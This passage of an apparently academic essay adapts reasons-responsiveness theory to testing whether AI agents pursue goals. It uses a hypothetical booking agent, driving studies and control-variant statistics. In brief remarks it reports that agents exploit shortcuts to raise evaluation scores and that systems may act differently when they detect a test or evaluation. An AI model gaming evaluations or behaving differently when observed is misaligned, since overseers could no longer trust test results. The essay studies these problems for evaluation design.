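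In 2006 Fischer was willing to strengthen the condition with "spheres of responsiveness", so that reacting only in remote and extreme scenarios might not be enough, though he did not say where the boundary should lie. By 2010 he acknowledged that many philosophers had resisted the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, and said that he could do without it. McKenna also favours requiring reactivity in more than one scenario. He would keep the standard for reactivity lower than the one for receptivity, but notes that it would be hard to say how much lower. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* modifies the theory in response to Fred's case by distinguishing weakly from strongly sufficient reasons.

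Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, treat reactivity as a matter of degree. In their example, Marcia has promised to pick you up from the airport but can't bring herself to get off the couch because of her depression. Thomas has made the same promise but stays at home to watch a film he has seen many times. Both would leave the house to collect a million dollars or escape a fire, so they pass the minimal test. Yet Marcia seems less responsible than Thomas. Coates and Swenson attribute this to a difference in reactivity, which is greater the closer the actual situation is to one in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A small change might have got Thomas out of the house, but Marcia would have needed a large one.

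This version is much easier to measure. If the €89 fare carries a compulsory charge and the next fare is €99 with no extras, an agent seeking the lowest price should switch as soon as the charge exceeds €10. A tester can raise the charge step by step and record when the agent switches. An agent that switches at €11 is far more reactive to price than one that switches only at €500, although both satisfy the original condition.

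The claim that an agent able to react to one reason can react to any is also less plausible for a trained network than for a person. The booking agent may have seen many baggage charges in training and learned to switch because of them, but seen hardly any compulsory seat charges. It could then list both kinds of charge correctly when asked but act on only one, so reacting to baggage charges would not show that it could react to seat charges.

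### Local blind spots

Todd and Tognazzini argue that the condition on receptivity has a similar gap. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise that slapping Jessica or Brian would hurt them and that this is a reason not to do it, but inexplicably he cannot see your pain as a reason not to slap you. His mechanism is receptive to many reasons and would react to some of them, so it seems moderately responsive. Yet it is hard to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

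Fischer and Ravizza might answer that Tony's pattern of recognition is too odd to count as understandable, but then his mechanism would fail the condition in every case. He would not be responsible even for slapping Jessica, though he can see why he shouldn't. Requiring someone who recognises one reason of a certain type to recognise every reason of that type doesn't help either, because Todd and Tognazzini change the example so that Tony is blind to all reasons involving pain and sensitive to every other type.

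Their preferred solution is to also require that the agent be able to recognise the sufficient reason that was actually present. This means that in some possible scenario the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. This requirement is also useful for testing machines. A booking agent may notice baggage charges, seat charges and card fees and still overlook every charge quoted in another currency. A tester who wants to know why it bought a ticket with a $30 surcharge should therefore vary that surcharge, however well the agent has done on the others.

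### Do mechanisms respond to reasons, or do agents?

Fischer and Ravizza attribute responsiveness to mechanisms because Sam, as an agent, would have shot the mayor whatever reasons he had. McKenna and others have since defended theories that attribute it to agents. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* states the usual idea in terms of agents. Roughly, an agent acts in a reasons-responsive way if and only if she would refrain in a range of possible scenarios in which she has sufficient reason to refrain.

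Frankfurt cases are a difficulty for this view, but they don't obviously defeat it. A vase packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Perhaps Sam likewise keeps his capacity to respond to reasons, and Jack's device would only stop him from using it. Locating the capacity in the agent also means that a tester doesn't have to decide when two mechanisms are the same, though she still has to decide whether "the agent" means the language model or the model together with the program around it.

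Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, raises another objection to the theory. Akrasia is weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement. In Ovenden's counterexample, someone acts intentionally through a process that is suitably responsive to reasons and for which she has taken responsibility, but intuitively the process doesn't guide her action. A chip that detected what its owner judged best, and made her do it whenever her will was about to fail, would illustrate the problem. Her behaviour would follow her reasons closely, and she might be grateful for the chip, but we might hesitate to say that she was in control.

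How much it matters which part of a system responds to reasons depends on what the test is for. If a filter replaced every expensive ticket the model chose with the cheapest one, the filter and the model together would steer towards low prices. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model did so on its own, and someone who later used it without the filter could unexpectedly end up with expensive tickets.

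In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) argues that an action responds to a reason if the reason explains it in the right way, even if one would often have occurred without the other in different circumstances. On this view, responding to a reason does not consist in any pattern across possible scenarios. The booking agent could then have bought one ticket because it was cheap, despite missing cheap tickets on most other pages. This is plausible for single actions, and it is a reason not to read too much into a failed trial. But to find out whether a price explains a purchase, a tester still has to change the price and see what happens, and one purchase explained by its price would not show that the agent was goal-directed.

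### Obstacles to turning the theory into a test

If strong responsiveness means responding to every sufficient reason, one clear failure refutes it, but no number of successes can prove it. A single success is enough to prove weak responsiveness, which repeated failures can't rule out. If the booking agent ignored extra charges on 1,000 pages, it might still switch on some other page with an enormous charge. The moderate version's condition for reactivity has the same form as weak responsiveness, so no finite set of trials could show that an agent lacked reactivity.

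The tester can get a definite answer by asking a narrower question. Suppose she specifies a population of pages, draws n of them at random, and finds that the agent never switches when it should. If its true rate of switching on such pages were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent switches on 3% of pages of this kind, the probability that it never switches in 100 trials is about 0.048. A hundred failures to switch are therefore good evidence that the agent switches on fewer than about 3% of such pages. It might still switch on some other kind of page, but an agent that so rarely reacted to extra charges would be a poor bargain hunter.

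A single success can also mislead. If a €79 fare appears at the top of the page, above the €89 one, an agent that habitually buys the top-row ticket will now buy the €79 one. The agent had sufficient reason to change its purchase, but it changed out of habit, not for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza's definition excludes this case because it requires the agent to do otherwise for the reason in question. The purchase record alone can't establish whether the agent did so.

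Their requirement that the agent recognise some moral reasons is easier to deal with, because a test of goals needs only instrumental reasons. Limiting the test to instrumental reasons also makes it clearer when a reason is sufficient. If an agent cares only about price, it has sufficient reason to choose a €99 option over a €129 one, whereas people may disagree about whether Sam's dislike of a tax gives him any reason to act.

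Fischer and Ravizza require regular receptivity to reasons but only limited reactivity, because we blame people who see what they ought to do and fail to do it. Pursuing a goal consists largely in doing what serves it, so a test of goals must also require regular reactivity. A booking agent that noticed every extra charge but avoided only those above €500 would meet Fischer and Ravizza's reactivity requirement, but it would not be looking for the lowest price.

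## Fixing the system and the mechanism under test

To find out whether an agent would have acted differently for a good reason, a tester has to change the reason and keep the agent the same. We rarely notice having to keep the agent the same when testing a person, because we roughly agree on where a person ends and their circumstances begin. With an AI system, that boundary could be drawn in at least five places.

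### Where the system ends

One option is to hold only the weights fixed, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay the same between conversations. All of the model's input then counts as part of its circumstances, and the verdict covers the model's behavior across all the jobs a developer might give it.

Developers usually put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before whatever the user writes, so most users never use the model without one. The weights and the system prompt together make up a particular product, such as one travel company's booking assistant. A verdict about that assistant may not hold for another company's assistant that runs on the same weights.

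The prompt may also lead the model to play a character, such as a thrifty travel agent who hates hidden fees. Different prompts can produce the same character, and the model may drop it halfway through a long conversation. A verdict about the character would describe the model's behavior while it plays that role. But the tester would need evidence other than thrifty purchases that the model is playing the character, or the test would be circular.

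The boundary could also include the whole agent, with its tools, its memory and the program around the model, since the whole agent spends the customer's money. A search tool that sorts fares by total price would then count towards the verdict, as would the filter that replaced expensive tickets.

The other extreme is to test a circuit during a single run. A circuit is a group of connected units inside the network that does a particular job. A verdict about a circuit that compares prices would explain how one purchase came about, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by a mechanism. The next purchase might depend on a different circuit.

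List argues that free will in an AI system would belong to "the system in its entirety" and not to the computer that implements it, much as a person has free will and her brain does not. But "the system in its entirety" could mean either the prompted model or the agent with its tools.

### How the boundary can change the verdict

Suppose an €89 fare is in the top row and a €99 fare is below it. The tester adds a sentence saying that the traveller has a suitcase, for which the first airline charges €40 and the second charges nothing. The booking agent buys the €99 ticket when this sentence is in the system prompt, but ignores it and buys the €89 ticket when it is in the user's message.

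If the weights are the mechanism, the sentence was an input in both trials, and the mechanism responded to it only when it was in the system prompt. A tester who had tried only the system prompt would pass the agent. If the system prompt is part of the mechanism, adding the sentence to it replaced one mechanism with another, so that trial doesn't show how either responds to reasons. Only the trial with the user's message counts, and the agent failed it.

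A company might also write "always buy the ticket in the top row" into the prompt because it earns a commission on those tickets. The assistant would then not switch to another ticket, however high the baggage charge. The same model might switch under a different prompt, but passing the assistant for that reason would repeat the mistake about Danielle and the blond puppy.

A workable rule is to declare the boundary of the system under test before the first trial and vary only what lies outside it. A tester who treats the whole agent as the system would present reasons in user messages and web pages, keep the system prompt fixed, and restore the same memory file before every run.

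The drawback is that every verdict is relative to the boundary drawn around the system. Two testers who draw it differently can reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong, and adding one line to the prompt may call for a new test. Declaring the boundary early stops a tester from picking whichever one gives the result she hoped for. Which boundary she should declare depends on who needs the answer. A customer should want a test of the assistant as it will run, while a developer who sells the model to many companies should repeat the test under many prompts.

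### Random sampling

The booking agent may buy the €89 ticket on one run and the €99 ticket on the next, even when nothing has changed, because a program picks the model's tokens partly at random. "Would act differently" is therefore too crude. Suppose a tester shows an agent the original page once, then a reason variant once, meaning a version altered so that there is sufficient reason to act differently. An agent that chose between the tickets by coin toss would buy the €89 ticket and then the €99 ticket in a quarter of such trials, and would look perfectly responsive in those trials.

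She should instead ask how much the reason changes the probability of an action. If p₀ is the probability that the agent buys the €99 ticket on the original page, and p₁ is the probability that it does so on the reason variant, the effect of the reason is

p₁ − p₀

For the coin-tossing agent, this is zero. To estimate it, she runs each page many times. If the agent buys the €99 ticket in 12 of 200 runs on the original page and in 164 of 200 on the reason variant, the estimated effect is 0.82 − 0.06 = 0.76. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate tends to be off, is

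√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.82 × 0.18/200) ≈ 0.032

so the true effect probably lies between about 0.70 and 0.82. With only ten runs of each page, one purchase against four would suggest an effect of 0.3, but the standard error would be about 0.18, too large to rule out chance. She should also run a control variant, a version altered in a way that gives no reason to act differently, such as a new background colour. The effect there should be close to zero.

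She could remove the randomness by making the program always pick the most probable token. But customers use the version with sampling, so she would be testing a different system. She might also lose information, since an agent that slightly favours a ticket could then behave exactly like one that strongly favours it.

How large the effect must be is a separate decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory to machines. They accept probabilistic systems but say that in practice we may need to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose, though they don't propose a number. An agent that switches in 2% of runs without a baggage charge and 12% with one is influenced by the charge, but it still makes the wrong purchase in 88% of the runs with the charge.

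An average can also hide two mechanisms. The agent might write out a comparison of fares in half its runs and then nearly always switch, but click straight away in the other half and never switch. Its overall switching rate of about 50% describes neither kind of run. Sorting the runs by mechanism afterwards is risky, because the baggage charge may have prompted some of the comparisons. It is safer to start every run from a saved point where the agent has already set out to compare fares, and only then show it the page.

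### What a tester can do with a machine

Nobody can change the tax policy and rerun the morning when Sam shot the mayor. If a psychologist asks Sam to decide again, he will remember the first time, and if she asks someone else, that person will differ from him in many ways. She can compare averages across groups of people, but she will learn less about Sam that way.

A tester can save the booking agent's weights, prompt, memory and conversation just before the page loads. She can then run 400 copies from that point, half with the baggage charge on the page and half without it. No copy's memory includes another copy's run. She can give one copy from each half the same sequence of random numbers. If the hardware repeats its calculations exactly, the first difference in the two copies' output must then come from the page. With access to the network's internals, she can also change the state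 that represents a fare, more precisely than any psychologist can edit a single belief in a person.

But copying the agent doesn't copy its environment. Prices on real travel sites keep changing, so she needs a recorded or simulated site, and the agent may behave differently if it detects signs that the site is fake. Someone who can access the model only through a company's website can't change its internal states and has to trust that the company didn't update the weights between runs.

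### When are two mechanisms the same?

Two runs of exact copies of an agent may still involve different mechanisms. Given the same prompt, the agent might compare fares on a short page but click on the top row of a long one. Fischer and Ravizza had no criterion for when two mechanisms in people are the same, theorists have not agreed on one since, and Fleig-Goldstein doubts that we can identify the relevant mechanisms at all.

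It is difficult to decide how much detail to include in the mechanism. If it includes every number the network computed and every random draw, it could only have produced the purchase it did, and nothing would count as reasons-responsive. If the mechanism is "whatever this network does", it covers both the price comparison and the top-row habit. An agent that bought a ticket out of habit would then pass the test because it would have compared prices on some other page.

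List argues that the exact physical state of someone's brain is too detailed to be a control variable, something that produces systematic changes in her actions when it changes. Her intention is a better candidate. By the same reasoning, a tester should avoid too much detail, look for a description such as "compares total prices", and check that purchases change systematically when the comparison does.

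This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. An agent might switch tickets when the baggage charge reaches €11 and also when it reaches €500, but at €500 it may have switched because it took the page for a scam. It is unclear whether that switch still comes from the price-comparing mechanism. Researchers could measure how much of the network's activity the two runs share, but that wouldn't establish how much overlap is enough to count as the same mechanism.

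A verdict about the declared system can hold even if we don't know how many mechanisms produce its behaviour. If the assistant reliably finds the lowest total price on many kinds of pages, it steers towards low prices whether it uses one mechanism or five. The uncertainty matters more for the claim that the assistant bought one particular ticket for a reason.

### Meaningful human control

Engineers already apply reasons-responsiveness to machines, though they draw the boundary of the system under test much more widely. "Meaningful human control" began as a popular but vague demand in the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person who only presses a button whenever a light goes on is present but does not have meaningful control.

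Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that we treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the humans and the machine together have to respond to reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that for a self-driving car, this system includes the vehicle, its operators, the surrounding traffic, and the social, legal and political infrastructure.

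Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which someone knows a thing only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. In their military example, a targeting system should detect any children present, and the plan of attack should change accordingly. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. Like the agent with the top-row habit, it gave right answers by relying on the wrong feature, and it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

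The second condition, tracing, adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate her own responsibility for it. Responsibility may trace back to an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink. Meeting the first condition doesn't guarantee the second. In *Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, Alasti (2024) argues that a mechanism could respond to moral reasons that belong to nobody in particular, so someone would still have to take responsibility for it.

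Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the tracking condition is also ambiguous. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, but it won't. A system could track her motivating reason, which favours the umbrella, or the normative reasons, which don't. Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons, partly because a manipulated person may act on her own beliefs and desires and still lack control. Someone testing for goals faces a similar choice when the booking agent has false information about a fare. The tester should make sure the agent has access to the true price, or she may conclude that it is indifferent to price when it only lacks the right information.

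Kozlovski raises a different problem: reasons sometimes don't favour any single action. If a customer cares about both money and sleep, there may be no clearly better choice between a €99 flight at dawn and a €105 flight at nine, so an agent that sticks with either has not failed. A good reason variant leaves no doubt about which ticket the agent should switch to.

Tracking a user's reasons and goal-directedness can each occur without the other. If a user cancelled every overpriced booking, she and the agent together would track her wish for a low price, even if the agent only clicked on the top row. An agent that pursued low prices so single-mindedly that it ignored her request for a direct flight would be goal-directed but would not track her reasons.

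### Measuring tracking in automated driving

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, made one of the first attempts to turn these conditions into numbers. They defined meaningful human control as

control = tracking + tracing

Tracking was the sum of scores for two human reasons, staying safe and passing a cyclist quickly. Tracing was the driver's or vehicle's knowledge multiplied by its capacity to perform the task. In a simulation, an automated car came up behind a wobbling cyclist 200 times. As the car gained experience, the cyclist moved into its path less often and the control score rose.

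Part of that rise comes from the formula, which increases the knowledge score after every encounter, however badly it went. Adding the two conditions also lets good tracking make up for absent tracing, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider both necessary. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that the sum and its equal weights are arbitrary. The simulated car also never reconsiders once it has started to overtake, which is a more serious problem for a test of reasons-responsiveness. If the cyclist swerves in front of it, the car doesn't react, even though it has an excellent reason to brake.

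A later framework scores the paths that a car could take. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking was illegal. A policymaker wants the car to obey the lane markings, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants plenty of space and no car following her for long. The score of a path T is

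S(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢSᵢ(T)

where Sᵢ(T) says how well the path fits party i's reasons on a scale from 0 to 1, wᵢ is that party's weight, and B(w) is a factor that shrinks as the weights become unequal and reaches zero if any party has no weight. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest of four options and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change the winner.

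This score measures how well a path fits people's reasons, but it doesn't show that the car's behaviour depends on them. A car that always overtook cyclists, leaving a small gap, would get the top score in this scenario. To test for tracking, the researchers would have to add, say, an oncoming lorry and see whether the car stayed behind the cyclist.

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, describes a supervisory layer that makes the car replan when its fit with human reasons falls below a threshold. The layer leaves the car's ordinary controller unchanged, so the car with the layer might respond to reasons that the controller alone would ignore.

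Suryana also reports a driving-simulator experiment that compared continuous shared steering with a mode in which car and driver handed control back and forth. Data from single events, such as driver and car pushing the wheel in opposite directions, were more informative about tracking than averages over a whole drive. These data could not establish tracing, because they were not a reliable measure of how responsible the drivers felt. The experiment relied partly on drivers' ratings of how well the car understood and worked with them. In another of Suryana's studies, drivers did not necessarily feel less safe when a car failed to brake or change lanes as they expected, if the situation didn't seem dangerous. A driver's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the car would have behaved differently if her reasons had been different.

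## Measuring whether a system recognises reasons and acts on them

To test whether the booking agent's purchases depend on reasons, a tester first writes down a goal hypothesis, such as "this agent seeks the lowest total price". The hypothesis determines what counts as a reason, so she should settle it before the first run, along with what counts as part of the system. She then writes a reason variant of each scenario, in which that goal favours a different ticket from the usual one, and a control variant, in which it doesn't.

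A control variant should be about as conspicuous as the reason variant. Suppose the reason variant adds a sentence saying that the airline charges €40 for the traveller's suitcase. An agent might avoid any fare with an extra charge, whether or not the charge applies. Changing the background colour would be a weak control because it wouldn't reveal this behaviour. Adding a sentence saying that the airline charges €40 for golf clubs, which this traveller doesn't have, would reveal it.

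The tester runs each version many times and gives every run under a reason variant two scores. For receptivity, she reads the notes the agent wrote before buying and checks whether they count the charge against the fare. For reactivity, she checks which ticket the agent bought. Whoever scores the notes shouldn't see the purchase, because someone who knows the agent bought the right ticket can easily read recognition into vague notes.

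Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, which tested whether 15 language models tailor their answers to hints about a user's preferences, such as her political views. One automated judge saw only a model's reasoning, and another saw only its answer. The researchers also showed 11 of the models the hints on their own and asked which preference each hint revealed. All 11 were right more than 80% of the time. In the main task, however, only 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the hint reached the model. A model may have good grounds for ignoring a user's politics, so the gap isn't necessarily a failure to act on reasons, but it shows why recognition and action need separate scores.

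The last step is to check that stronger reasons have larger effects. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) note in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that nearly all philosophers accept that one reason can favour an action more than another does. If the next fare costs €10 more, a €5 baggage charge is not a sufficient reason to switch, which makes it an especially strict control. An agent that switched as often at €5 as at €40 would be reacting to the mention of a charge rather than to the total price.

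### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester writes ten scenarios, each with a reason variant and a control variant, and runs each variant 20 times. The reasons include baggage charges, seat charges, card fees and surcharges in dollars. Each page has one alternative ticket that the reason favours, and the tester counts the action as changed if the agent buys that ticket.

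Under the reason variants, the agent's notes recognise the reason in 180 of 200 runs, and the agent changes its action in 124. Under the control variants, it changes its action in 16 of 200 runs. This gives:

- receptivity: 180/200 = 0.90
- reactivity: 124/200 = 0.62
- rate of change under control variants: 16/200 = 0.08
- effect of the reasons: 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54

Cross-tabulating the two scores shows whether the agent fails to recognise reasons or fails to act on them. Suppose it recognised the reason and switched in 118 runs, recognised it but didn't switch in 62, and neither recognised it nor switched in 14. In most of the runs where it didn't switch, it had noticed the reason, so printing the charges in larger type would not help much. In the remaining six runs, it switched without mentioning the reason. At the control rate of 8%, it would switch in only one or two of the 20 runs without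 recognition, so it may sometimes act on a charge it doesn't mention.

If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the effect would be

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 0.039

and the 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.62. But 20 runs of one scenario are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about how the agent handles extra charges. They share the same page, the same kind of charge and the same wording. If the agent can't convert dollars, it will probably fail nearly all 20 runs of the dollar scenario, and the last 19 failures will add little to what she learned from the first.

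Suppose the agent switched in 20, 20, 19, 18, 17, 14, 9, 5, 2 and 0 of the 20 runs under the ten reason variants, and in 1, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1 under the matching controls. The tester can compute an effect for each scenario and treat the ten effects as her data. They range from −0.05 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of about 0.40. The standard error is now

0.40/√10 ≈ 0.13

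With only ten scenarios, the 95% interval extends about 2.26 standard errors either way, from roughly 0.25 to 0.83. The average effect is still clearly above zero, but she knows much less about its size than the first interval suggested.

More runs of the same ten scenarios would hardly narrow this interval. Spreading the same number of runs over 40 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, would roughly halve the interval's width if the new scenarios varied as much as the old ones. Gema and colleagues resample whole scenarios when estimating uncertainty, because treating related runs as independent would overstate the precision of the estimates.

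The tester also needs a rule for what counts as an effect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts and measured how often a behaviour occurred in 30 responses to each version. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, counted it as not changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. By that rule, the booking agent responds to the reason in six scenarios, doesn't respond in three, and falls between the thresholds in one. A customer learns more from this breakdown than from the average, since she may care a great deal about whether dollar surcharges are among the three where the agent doesn't respond.

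### Reasons depend on an assumed goal

This procedure is circular. The tester wants to find out whether the agent has a goal, but she has to assume a goal to identify instrumental reasons. A €40 baggage charge is a reason to switch tickets if the agent seeks the lowest total price, but it is irrelevant if the agent seeks the lowest advertised fare. In the second case, the variant she labelled a reason variant is a control.

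Knoks and Slavkovik find the same dependence in reinforcement learning, where actions count as good or right only relative to some standard, such as a reward function. In one of their toy problems, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one possible state, the reward function gives three points for killing three people, so killing them is right relative to that function. Calculating rewards can't establish that the reward function was the right standard to use.

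*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) bases its formal definition of intention on the assumption that an AI system can be understood as using a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how far this holds for language models.

The tester can reduce the problem by comparing rival goal hypotheses on the same data. She writes down in advance what each hypothesis predicts for every page, and includes at least one hypothesis on which the agent has no goal at all. In the following invented results, the agent saw three pages 20 times each:

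| Page | Lowest total price | Lowest advertised fare | Top-row habit | What the agent bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €120 fare in the top row, €89 fare in the sixth, no extras | €89 | €89 | €120 | €89 in 18 runs, €120 in 2 |
| €89 fare with a €40 charge in the top row, €99 fare below | €99 | €89 | €89 | €89 in 17 runs, €99 in 3 |
| €99 fare in the top row, €89 fare with a €40 charge below | €99 | €89 | €99 | €89 in 16 runs, €99 in 4 |

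A goal of finding the lowest advertised fare predicts 51 of the 60 purchases, compared with 25 for the lowest total price and 23 for a habit of choosing the top row. This suggests that the agent is pursuing low advertised fares. A tester who had considered only total price would have seen the agent switch in 3 of 20 runs on the second page and concluded that it was not pursuing a goal. The agent will find low advertised fares on unfamiliar pages, and airlines that hide their charges will exploit it.

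The comparison is still partly circular. It can only find the best hypothesis on the list, and a contrived enough goal, such as "buy exactly the tickets that this agent bought", will fit any record perfectly. The tester should therefore prefer simple hypotheses and check the best one on pages she hasn't used before. She can refine the comparison with formal scores of how well a goal predicts behaviour, and with experiments that guarantee an outcome in advance and check whether the agent still acts to bring it about.

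### Tests of explanations and composite scores

Most existing measures of AI agents score success at a task. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey many of them, including a navigation score that rewards an agent for reaching its destination by a short path. A high score shows that the agent reaches its destination efficiently, but not what it would do if it had reason to go elsewhere. Lassiter and Bent also report that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores and that evaluations seldom detect this.

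Morgan Porter's 2024 paper *Moral Agency in Silico* came closer to testing for reasons-responsiveness. Porter gave four language models a dilemma about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or two pedestrians. The models rated both outcomes on a scale from −100 to +100 and chose between them. All four sacrificed the passenger, but changed their choice when the passenger became their "mother". Porter then increased the number of pedestrians step by step until the models switched back to sacrificing the passenger, which took between 3 and 20 pedestrians.

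But the study had no control variants. When friends pleaded with the models, the number of pedestrians needed rose from 8 to 10 for ChatGPT-4 and from 20 to 500 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a system's goal is to minimise deaths, pleading friends give it no reason to change its choice, so this condition could have served as a control. Porter's hypothesis would have failed only if the models' decisions had stayed the same, so a change caused by social pressure counted in its favour as much as one caused by extra lives. Some ratings also fell outside the scale, including −175 from o1-preview, which makes it doubtful that the choices rested on careful calculations.

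*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) also tested only what a model said, using a single answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad pushed the discussion towards morally loaded terms, then stipulated a finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it didn't cleanly withdraw what it had said. This bears on whether a model is committed to its claims, but a booking agent could fail such a test and still reliably find cheap tickets.

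Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure for regulators and developers, which they call the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators would give a system between 0 and 4 points for each of five features of its behaviour: purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), temporal commitment (T) and coherence (C). Volition here means starting actions without a prompt, and temporal commitment means persisting over time and through interruptions. The overall score is the average:

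(P + F + V + T + C)/5

This score determines a system's level, from 0 to 4. A system reaches level 1 at a score of 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari think oversight should increase with the level. They estimate that a hypothetical program for drafting and revising contracts would score about 3.0, and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve its key clauses.

The average is a poor measure of goal-directedness because high scores for other features can make up for a lack of purpose. A booking agent with scores of 4 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 0 for volition, 2 for temporal commitment and 4 for coherence would average 2.4. A system that starts many projects but has no stable aim could score 0, 3, 4, 2 and 3 and have the same average. A regulator might want to watch both, but only the booking agent steers towards an outcome. The five separate scores would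 be more useful than the average, particularly since the proposed tasks include stress tests that disturb a system while it works. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet run the test on real systems, and they warn that a system might simulate intentional behaviour during an evaluation without showing it in use.

Some researchers design agents to act on reasons instead of testing whether existing agents do. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) add a "moral shield" to a reinforcement learner, which restricts it to actions that conform with the normative reasons the system has recognised. Faroldi's reasons-based agents (2025) are another example of this approach. If an architecture represents reasons explicitly, a tester can inspect them directly, which makes receptivity easier to score. But a good result might be due entirely to the shield, so the tester should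 also test the learner without it.

### An experiment with safety evidence

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) carried out something close to the full procedure. Four models, GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to decide whether to deploy an AI system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, and could first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez varied how likely the inspection was to reveal a problem, how severe the problem might be, the penalty for inspecting and how the prompt described the evidence. Each model went through all 900 resulting scenarios five times.

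Suppose that a model wants points and that every undetected problem would make the launch fail. If the probability of a problem is p, launching without an inspection is worth 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average. Inspecting at a cost of c and cancelling if there is a problem is worth 100(1 − p) − c. Inspecting is therefore better when

150p > c

If the inspection uses 30 points, the model should skip it when p is 10%, since 15 is less than 30, and inspect when p is 70%, since 105 is more than 30. The same is true if the inspection uses 60 points. On this hypothesis, the probability is a strong reason.

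Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% had only a modest effect, increasing the rate of inspection by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Sonnet and 13 for o3, while Opus inspected nearly every time regardless. Severity mattered much more. o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the possible problem was negligible and in 89% when it was severe. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when doing so lost them no points and carried no further obligations, but deducting 60 points for inspecting reduced the rate to between 18% and 72%.

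These results fit a goal of avoiding serious harm when the sacrifice is reasonable better than a goal of maximising points. However, a points-seeking model would also have some reason to consider severity, because a negligible problem is unlikely to make a launch fail. The most severe problem also differed in kind, since it involved bias against a protected group and legal exposure. Opus inspected in 85% of runs even when the problem was negligible, which might reflect great caution or just a habit of inspecting whenever a prompt offers the option. The models chose between labelled options in a single exchange, so the experiment doesn't establish that they would look for such evidence on their own.

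### Changes caused by irrelevant wording

The control variants exist because language models sometimes change their behaviour when nothing relevant has changed. Karvonen and colleagues found an example when they asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program. One function in the program returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

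Gemma's error resembles the top-row habit. An input called "max" is usually a maximum, just as the top row usually contains the cheapest fare, and Gemma apparently relied on the name without tracing the calculation. Other changes have no obvious explanation. For example, small edits to a prompt changed the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) searched for the sources of such effects inside models and found that the models' representations of the question and of filler words can change how they frame a situation and their final answer.

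Irrelevant wording has the most influence when a decision is close. Tafveez described the safety evidence either as a report that might exist or as diffuse background records. Across all the scenarios, changing how the evidence was presented left 74% to 97% of decisions the same. But among selected cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, switching from background records to a possible report reversed 48% to 80% of decisions. The wording of the probability and severity also had to change slightly, so the framing may not explain all of these reversals.

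For the booking agent, each control should start from a page where the price difference between the tickets is about the same as in the reason variant it accompanies. If the alternative ticket costs €200 more, hardly any irrelevant sentence will make the agent buy it, so controls run only on such pages will give a misleadingly low rate. If it costs €2 more, the same sentence might change many purchases.

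### Stated reasons that omit the real ones

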